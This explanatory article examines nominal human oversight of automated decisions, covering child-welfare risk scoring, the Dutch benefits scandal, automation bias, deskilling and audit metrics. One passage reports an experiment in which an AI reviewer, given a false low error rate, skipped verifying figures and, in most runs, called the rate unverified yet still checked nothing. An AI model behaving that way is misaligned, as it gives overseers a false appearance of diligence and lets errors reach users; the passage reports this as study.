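# Nominal human oversight, rubber-stamping and moral crumple zones

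## What makes human oversight real or merely nominal?

Human oversight means that a person monitors, checks or approves an automated system's outputs and has the power to change or stop them. Lawmakers and employers often require it where those outputs could cause someone to lose a benefit, a job or custody of a child. Typically, the system does the substantive work, such as scoring, ranking or drafting, and a person approves the result. Critics suspect that many of these people oversee very little. Oversight is nominal when a person is formally assigned to it but lacks the information, skill, time, authority or motive to do it.

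Researchers have often studied the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When a teacher or a relative phones in a report, a screener questions the caller, looks up the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that the county adopted in 2016. The model returns a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later enter foster care. The screener recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides. A supervisor who wants to close a case that scored 18 or higher must follow a special procedure and write down the reasons.

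Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at a county child welfare hotline. The staff made the final decision on every case, but most knew very little about how the algorithm calculated its score. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. An analytics team held monthly meetings on how often staff went against high scores, but nobody on the hotline knew what rate was acceptable. Some admitted that they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgement.

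A reviewer is the person whose approval or decision the procedure requires, whatever their job title, such as the supervisor in that office. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without a check that could have led to a different answer. This definition is harder to apply to a supervisor who reads the file, disagrees with the score and follows it anyway. She did check, but if the pressure to agree was strong enough, her check could not have changed the answer, and the effect on the family is the same as if she had not checked.

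### In the loop, on the loop, and setting the rules

Writers on the subject usually describe reviewers by their position relative to a "loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead describes them by their causal role. A human in the loop is a gate, because no decision comes out without that person's contribution. This is true of any reviewer whose sign-off is mandatory, however routine the signing has become. A human on the loop is a switch, because the system decides by default and the person can step in to stop or change the outcome. On a well-known engineering scale of automation levels, a computer that acts only if the human approves sits one step below a computer that acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those two steps.

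Other overseers set rules in advance or review results in bulk. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, mention "human in command" as a model alongside the other two, while Baum and Laux treat advance rule-setting and periodic review as further ways of being on the loop. These overseers act on the process rather than on individual decisions. The officials who set the Allegheny threshold at 18 can change what happens to next year's families, but they will not notice a mistake about the family on the phone today. Sometimes this is the only control available. A driver can confirm a lane change or overrule a car's choice of route, but emergency braking happens too fast for that, so a person can at most adjust its sensitivity in advance.

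A person's role depends on the decision in question and on how the office works in practice. The Allegheny supervisor is formally a gate, but for scores above 18, investigation is the default and closing the case takes extra work, so the supervisor functions much like a switch. High scores were common. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that 29.3% of the children in referrals open to staff discretion reached the threshold in the tool's first two years.

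### Four conditions for effective oversight

Being in the right position is usually necessary for effective oversight, but it is not enough. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

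Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to what is at stake. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office where everyone ignores the reviewer's objections. Hotline supervisors have real power over individual cases, and they do close cases with high scores. They have less power over the model. Staff can comment on scores they think are mistaken, but several told Kawakami and colleagues that the replies only explained why the score was right, and some stopped commenting.

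Epistemic access means sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would achieve. The hotline staff knew a lot about the cases, such as that a father whose record seemed to have raised a score was in jail and had no contact with the child, or that a string of reports came from parents feuding over custody. But they had to guess how the model worked, and they even made a game of predicting its scores. Many guesses were good. However, staff believed that every extra person on a report raised the score, when extra children in fact lower it, and one supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a repeat run with no visible change in the inputs. Someone in this position can often tell that a score looks odd, but she can't tell whether the model has already counted the fact that worries her, in which case adjusting for it would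 count it twice.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. People can lose it when they are exhausted, or when a job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. On a hotline, the likely threats are a long shift and a run of scores that all look reasonable. Automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself) would also set in under these conditions.

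Real oversight requires fitting intentions. The reviewer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else affected. Malice can undermine these intentions, and so can ordinary incentives. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs stand. The Allegheny procedure has this requirement. Its designers hoped that writing out reasons would make staff reflect, but staff found it tedious, and Kawakami and colleagues think the wish to avoid the extra work sometimes influenced their decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to stop a reviewer with bad intentions, though a more satisfying job could make good intentions more likely.

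Competence is deliberately left off the list because the other conditions already cover knowing what to do and being able to do it. Someone inspecting an office, however, will find it easier to ask about information, competence, time, authority and incentives. Authority is the causal power that the organisation grants, and incentives shape intentions. Time affects both knowledge and power, since a hurried reviewer cannot learn enough, and a reviewer who has only an instant to press the override button may have no power at all. Self-control has no single counterpart in this plainer list. It requires time, rest and work that a person can stay focused on.

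Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough. That is reasonable, but it means two people could agree on every fact about the Allegheny hotline and still disagree about whether its oversight is effective.

### Understanding without authority, and authority without understanding

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows that a reviewer can have a lot of power without knowing why a case was flagged. From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used a model to pick out applicants who might be committing fraud. A civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand but received no information about why its score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that reviewers could label a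 parent a fraudster however small the error, and the parent might then owe tens of thousands of euros. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their detection methods, which gave them a reason to find fraud even where there was none. Benefit payments stopped as soon as the model selected someone, so in Baum and Laux's terms the civil servant was a gate for the fraud label and at most a switch for the suspension.

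A person can also understand a case without having the authority to decide it. An Allegheny screener who has spent an hour on the phone may understand that a score of 19 reflects a custody feud, but she can only recommend what to do. The caseworkers who must then carry out the investigations never see the score. Some complained to a supervisor about cases that seemed needless to them, and the supervisor found it hard to explain why those cases had been sent for investigation.

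Child welfare staff in Douglas County, Colorado, had authority over decisions and used it freely, but they understood little about their risk-scoring tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of meetings on 207 maltreatment reports, in some of which the team could consult a risk score from 1 to 20. The caseworkers had three hours of training and spent about 12 minutes on each report, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. Yet only two decisions changed because of a high score, and the researchers found no statistical link between scores and decisions. The teams were clearly not rubber-stamping the scores, probably in part because they had been told to discuss each report before looking at its score. It is less clear that they were overseeing the tool, since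 they never questioned a score that agreed with them and usually explained away one that did not. The study covers a single county soon after the tool was introduced, with a camera in the room. A similar score seems to have mattered more in Allegheny County, whose *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that investigations of low-risk referrals became less likely after the tool was introduced.

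Reviewers who lack authority may also feel that they understand less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports, so they do not show that the participants actually knew less.

Sterz and colleagues point out that three of the four conditions for effective oversight (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) together amount to moral responsibility. An effective reviewer is therefore a responsible one who also meets the fourth condition, fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacks power or knowledge is not fully responsible for a failure, while one who didn't care is, but organisations may blame both. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a human who absorbs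 the blame for a system over which they had little control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against scapegoating reviewers for failures in the setup's design.

### Humanwashing and fictional oversight

The Dutch authorities could have truthfully announced that a human reviewed every flagged case. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of statement in *Humanwashing*. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language that presents a system in the best light without disclosing its drawbacks. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people but gives them almost no information about what the human does.

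Their explanation is partly historical. In early work on remotely operated robots, the loop was a control circuit in which a person received information from sensors and sent instructions to the machine. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only keeping him informed, usually without expecting him to act. A system that scores benefit claims has no such control circuit, but the phrase still suggests control even where the person only receives information. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether it refers to training the system or to making decisions with it, what effect the human has, and what the evidence for that effect is. If the human has no evident effect on decisions, they suspect humanwashing.

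Criticism of "in the loop" as a metaphor goes a little too far, since Baum and Laux show that the phrase can have an exact meaning. The criticism that it offers false reassurance still holds, because a human who approves every decision is still in the loop.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) defines fictional human oversight by the arrangement itself, not by the words people use for it. The term covers ostensibly supervised arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. An organisation can have this problem without meaning to mislead anyone, and its managers may well believe in their own procedure. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is. It does add a necessary caution to Wilson and colleagues' last question. When reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the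 model may be very good or the review may be a formality. The approval rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers accept, does not distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires the catch rate, the share of the system's wrong recommendations that reviewers stop.

### What reviewers are for

Judging reviewers by their catch rate assumes that their job is to catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles, including correcting mistakes, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and providing someone to hold accountable. It also explains that adding a person to a machine creates a new hybrid system with its own problems. Lawmakers miss this when they expect the system to combine the strengths of people and machines, which engineers have compared in lists since the 1950s.

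Oversight can succeed at one of these purposes and fail at another. Cheng and colleagues compared the Allegheny staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated was 9 percentage points with the staff deciding, and would have been 20 without them. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the treatment was fairer, since the need for protection may differ between groups. The tool was also better than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, so by that measure the staff made things worse. The staff would answer that they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, not whether the child would be in foster care within two years.

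Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that many people do not know the county uses the tool. A parent who does find out can at least ask the supervisor who made the decision to account for it. The supervisor can explain what the caller alleged and why it seemed serious, but she cannot explain the score, because the county chose not to tell her how it works.

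## Why do people monitor reliable machines badly?

Allegheny County could solve some of its supervisors' problems by explaining the model to them or by shortening the form they fill in after an override. Others come from monitoring itself. Psychologists first studied these in control rooms and cockpits, where people have to watch a machine that rarely fails and step in when it does.

### Bainbridge's ironies

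*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account. It is mostly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Engineers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, but they end up depending on him in the hardest moments.

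People monitor reliable machines badly because designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Designers don't choose the remaining tasks to suit people's strengths, and they may give little thought to supporting the operator. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automation and, when it isn't working, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may handle the plant like a novice, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading means a fault in the plant or their own clumsy move. They also take over just when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

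Monitoring also weakens operators' knowledge, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Even an expert needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must respond to an alarm at once has no time to do this.

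Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The machine therefore needs an alarm, but somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and an operator will not keep checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

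Bainbridge's most far-reaching argument concerns computers that make decisions faster than a person can, using more factors and more exact criteria. She concluded that the person monitoring such a computer "has been given an impossible task". Nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's view when the operator disagrees with a decision.

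"Impossible" is right if the person has the same information as the machine and no extra time, but it is too strong for many other cases. The Allegheny staff who knew that a father was in jail could use that fact, which the score might not reflect, without being better than the model at statistics. People can also often recognise a bad answer even when they could not quickly produce a better one. Bainbridge herself allowed that an operator could follow a computer's reasoning if it used methods and criteria he could understand and a pace he could keep up with, though this might make the computer less efficient.

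She also thought monitoring was one of the worst kinds of job, because it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility. At one automated plant she knew of, the night operators ran the process by hand unless managers stayed on site.

### What later accidents showed

In a 2017 paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch compared these predictions with the accidents of the following decades and found close matches. Strauch, a former investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, had helped to investigate several of the accidents.

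One accident happened on a cruise ship. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system, and when the ship began to wander, they raised the system's steering limit to silence the alarms. They then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. He saw turns he couldn't explain and took manual control, as operators are taught to do, but his corrections made the swings larger until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had written that an operator who takes over may make the process oscillate.

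Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. When a Boeing 747 bound for San Francisco lost power in one engine, the autopilot steered harder and harder against the imbalance. It disengaged when it reached its limit, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The crew recovered only just in time. Calling a supervisor does not always help. After an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, controllers in Edmonton misread the alarms for more than 17 hours, and the supervisors they called in agreed with the wrong diagnosis.

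Strauch was most troubled by a mistake that pilots kept repeating. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline crews failed to watch their airspeed on approach because they believed the automatic throttle was controlling it. The later crews made this mistake even though the industry had investigated and publicised the earlier accidents. The airline involved in the 2013 crash told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

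But accidents also became rarer over the same period. Around 1983, the United States often had two or three major air accidents a year. Strauch, writing in 2017, cited only two fatal commercial accidents since the start of 2009. He partly credits better automation, such as systems that warn pilots of high ground. Bainbridge's paper explains well how human monitoring fails, but it doesn't show that automated systems are more dangerous overall.

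Accident reports are also a biased sample, since nobody investigates a flight that a pilot's small correction kept safe. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that engineers have long treated human variability as a defect, even though systems mostly work because people adjust to conditions designers did not foresee. They cite anaesthetic teams who reconfigured a new monitor before every heart operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The adjustments became so routine that the teams called the reconfigured screen "normal".

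### Why rare errors get through

Psychologists call the loss of attention over a long, uneventful watch the vigilance decrement. People can also tire of the alarms meant to keep them attentive, a problem called alert fatigue. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (2026) covers 1,700 bowel examinations in Montreal, about half of them with software that points out possible growths. With the software, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 49.9% of the first three examinations of their day and in 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at around 40% all day, so the software's advantage had disappeared by the fourth examination. The timing fits alert fatigue but doesn't prove it, because this was a secondary analysis and not a trial of fatigue. Approval fatigue may be a similar problem for people who must grant an AI agent's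 requests one after another.

People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, a separate effect called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in laboratory searches in 2005, and it appears even when people can look for as long as they like. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

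In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists saw contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the ordinary workload.

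The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made them less careful there, not more. The researchers could not run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would have noticed if half the patients in their clinic suddenly had cancer.

The effect seems to arise because people become less willing to call a doubtful image a target, which is sensible when targets are rare, and because they stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* summarises eye-tracking work suggesting that in over a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the tumour. Haste may cause some laboratory misses, since observers can catch mistakes when they are allowed to correct their last answer.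 But haste can't explain all of them. Wolfe and others tried forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together, and neither improved detection of rare targets.

People's chance of spotting a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is, not just on how often something is wrong. Players in a game who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If reviewers behave similarly, they could still miss a very unusual mistake by a system that makes a familiar one every day.

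### Following the aid instead of the instruments

A reviewer usually has a machine's advice as well as a case to inspect, which allows two kinds of mistake, both forms of automation bias. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

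Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment they published in 1999, which Skitka describes in the NASA report *Automation*. Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

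The aid stayed silent on six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, or 65%. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The unaided students were less alert than the 3% figure suggests. On the 88 events where the other group's aid worked properly, they gave the correct response only about 72 times. The scoring was easier on the six silent events, because any response counted as noticing. The students with the aid got about 83 of the 88 right, and they also did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. So the aid improved total performance but made its users much worse at the cases where it failed,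 which the total alone would not show.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it was right just over 81% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain the result well. In Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka offers several explanations: people like to save mental effort, they try less hard when they share a task, they feel less responsible for a shared result, and they may treat the computer as an authority.

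Students who take part for course credit have little at stake, but professional pilots made similar mistakes. In another simulator experiment that Aviation Today describes, pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Yet the same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A pilot who shut down the engine may have failed to look at the other indicators, looked and discounted them, or looked without taking in what they showed.

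Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that simple instruction does not remove it. Skitka's students, for example, had already been told, in effect, not to trust the machine completely.

### Do reviewers lose the skill to disagree?

Deskilling means losing skill at a task because a machine now does it. It was among Bainbridge's main worries, and the best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that began using polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000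 colonoscopies.

The researchers compared examinations done without the software before and after it arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Even with the software, the rate in the later period was 25.3%, though its difference from the original 28.4% could be due to chance.

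This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed in between. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

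There are further reasons for caution. The two clinics with the highest starting rates fell most, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance, so much of the overall fall came from five people. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change.

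A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

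| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial could have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall, but its results are also compatible with a fall as small as 11%, so a modest decline would fit both studies. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

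Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the tool. That would reassure a clinic giving up its software, but it is less reassuring about oversight, because a reviewer keeps working with the machine, as the Polish doctors did.

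A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years of use. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this reassuring and notes that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study came from a single centre, and developers of the software co-wrote it. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have hidden a loss of skill.

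The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence so far better supports a possible drop in effort or attention while a tool is in regular use than a lasting loss of ability. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation is still unresolved. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combined five trials and found that trainees detect more adenomas with the software. It calls the effect of training with the software on their later unaided work "the priority question for future research".

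### From control rooms to desks

If these mechanisms hold, reviewers should catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as the machine improves. Errors become rarer, so reviewers stop looking sooner. The advice is usually right, so checking it is seldom worth the effort. Reviewers also work through fewer cases on their own, so they get less practice at the judgement they would need to disagree. Warning them that the machine is fallible should help little.

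Harm can fall even when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose that reviewers missed 12% of a machine's errors when it was wrong in half of its cases and 30% when it was wrong in one case out of 100, as the radiologists did with cancers. Out of 1,000 cases, 60 errors would get past them with the unreliable machine and three with the reliable one. The public is much better off with the reliable machine because it makes fewer errors. The reviewers would stop 440 of the unreliable machine's errors but only seven of the reliable one's, so an organisation that counts on them as its main safeguard for a reliable machine is counting on a check that stops seven errors in 1,000 cases.

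The mechanisms also imply that people are most likely to miss unusual errors and errors where the machine raises no concern. When a child-abuse hotline's tool gives a low score to a child in danger, it fails in the same way as the aid that stayed silent in Skitka's experiment. Allegheny's special procedure applies when supervisors close cases with high scores, so it doesn't protect against this kind of error.

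Some of this research applies to offices more than the rest. The vigilance decrement concerns signals that pass while nobody is paying attention, but a benefits file stays on the desk until someone deals with it. The loss of fine manual timing hardly matters either, because an official rarely has to take over within seconds. The loss of knowledge through disuse should matter just as much in an office. The prevalence effect seems likely to carry over in part, because it persists when people have unlimited time. But the experiments involve looking for objects in images, and we can only guess whether the effect is equally strong when people look for a bad reason in a written file.

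Automation bias is the hardest to transfer to offices, because Skitka's students could compare the simulator's aid with gauges that they knew were always right. A caseworker has only a caller's account, an incomplete record and her own impression. This could make her more dependent on the score, since nothing in the file plainly contradicts it, or readier to dismiss it, since she can always find a reason to. Caseworkers in Douglas County discussed each report before they saw its score and then mostly ignored the score, which shows that deference isn't automatic. But their tool was new and few of them relied on it, whereas the mechanisms predict the most trouble with a machine that has been right for years.

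Office workers also get less feedback on their mistakes than pilots do. A pilot who lets the airspeed drop will find out within minutes. A supervisor who wrongly closes a case may hear about it months later, if the family is reported again, and one who wrongly orders an investigation may never find out. Bainbridge thought operators learned how a process behaves only through use and feedback on the results. On that view, even a supervisor who overrules the score every week may not get better at judging when to.

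## How can a rubber stamp be told from justified agreement?

An office that gets little feedback on its mistakes can still count how often its reviewers agree with the machine, but that number alone is very weak evidence of how well they review.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 30 at random without opening a file. Since 3% of the recommendations are wrong, she can expect to catch about one error and reject about 29 sound recommendations. A second reviewer reads every file and rejects exactly the 30 wrong ones. Both approve 97% of the recommendations, but the first can expect to catch only about 3% of the errors, while the second catches all of them.

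A low approval rate is no better proof of careful review than a high one. Someone who rejected half of the recommendations at random would catch about half of the errors, but would also reject about 485 sound recommendations.

### What an approval rate can rule out

The approval rate becomes more useful once an auditor knows how often the system is wrong. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject. If they approve a share *a* of all recommendations, they reject 1 − *a*. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, reviewers catch at most (1 − *a*)/*e* of its errors, even if every recommendation they reject is wrong.

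If reviewers approve 97% of the recommendations of a system that errs 20% of the time, then out of 1,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong and the reviewers reject 30. They catch at most 15% of the errors and let through at least 170. This calculation is informative only when the system errs more often than the reviewers reject. If the system made 30 errors in 1,000, the same reviewers could have caught anywhere from none to all of them.

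The error rate, *e*, is hard to estimate. The office can't get it from its own overrides, because it is unclear whether those overrides track the errors. A vendor's test results may come from easier cases than the office's. The auditor also has to count a draft that a reviewer corrects and then signs as a partial override.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the share of the system's correct recommendations that reviewers reject. If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of recommendations they reject is

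1 − *a* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Many pairs of *c* and *f* produce the same approval rate. For the random reviewer, both are 3%, while for the careful reviewer, *c* is 100% and *f* is 0%.

An auditor needs to know how often a reviewer rejects sound work as well as how often it rejects faulty work, because "rejecting everything would otherwise look like perfect detection" (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) reports on an automated review system for AI-written code that rejected 76% of the faulty changes, a rate that sounds respectable on its own, but also rejected 66% of the sound ones.

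Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of skill. It assumes that reviewers see noisy evidence of a fault and reject a case when the evidence passes some threshold. Their skill is how well the evidence separates bad cases from good ones, and the threshold is a choice. The usual index is *d′* = z(*c*) − z(*f*), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Reviewers who reject at random score zero, and the code-review system scores about 0.3. In an example from Gan and Gan, reviewers who catch 50% of errors with 5% false alarms score 1.645. With exactly the same skill, they would catch 79% if they accepted 20% false alarms. So when a catch rate rises after a training course, the reviewers may have learned something or may just have become readier to say no. (The simple formula assumes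 that the evidence is equally noisy for good and bad cases.)

A low catch rate is also not enough to tell why a reviewer missed errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, separates whether the relevant information was available from whether the reviewer noticed it and how she interpreted it. The distinction matters because more training won't help a reviewer who never had the information.

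Both rates require someone to know whether each recommendation was right. An auditor can check a figure in a financial brief against the company's accounts. But after a call to a child-abuse hotline, later events may never settle whether the county should have investigated. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give fairness as another example, because it has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once.

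### Testing influence when nobody knows the right answer

An auditor who doesn't know the right answers can still measure how much the recommendation influences the decision. The auditor randomly shows some reviewers a high score and others a low score on the same or comparable files. Suppose reviewers investigate 90% of the families with a high score and 10% of those with a low one. Because the files were alike, the score must have caused the difference, and the contents of the files had little effect on the decision. If the figures were 52% and 48%, the reviewers would be deciding mostly from the files.

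Results in between are harder to interpret, because a sensible reviewer should give a good recommendation some weight. The test also can't show whether the reviewers' own judgement is better than the machine's. And a false score could harm a real family. An auditor can use closed files instead, though reviewers may then realise they are being tested. The auditor can also withhold the score at random rather than falsify it.

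In a related experiment, *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) varied what an AI reviewer was told about the error rate in financial briefs drafted by another AI model. The reviewer could look up each of a brief's nine figures in company accounts. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the drafts. When Lijo told the reviewer this, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. He then repeated the false rate but added an instruction to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then looked up nothing.

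The experiment shows why an auditor shouldn't take a cautious remark in the file as evidence that the reviewer checked. It doesn't show how people would behave, because these reviewers were software whose instructions specified the costs of checking and of errors.

### Was there time to check?

Another test compares the time a reviewer has for each file with the time a proper review takes, which requires neither the right answers nor an error rate. A reviewer who signs off 400 files in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks. If a proper review takes ten minutes, she can properly review at most 48 of them, or 12%.

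*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) writes the general condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time a proper review takes, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. If *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers must skip some outputs or review each less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions reduce the hours examiners get for each application. After a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

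Disputes will usually be about *L*. Seventy-two seconds may be enough to match an invoice to an order, but the teams in Douglas County spent about 12 minutes on each maltreatment report. An auditor can settle much of the dispute by timing a few careful people on the same files.

Like the bound on the catch rate, the time check works in only one direction. It can rule out a proper review if there was too little time for one, but it can't prove that one took place. Logs can also record the wrong interval. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which found that people approved more of AI agents' code as they gained reviewing experience, measured the hours from when the code was submitted to when it was reviewed, including any time it spent waiting in a queue.

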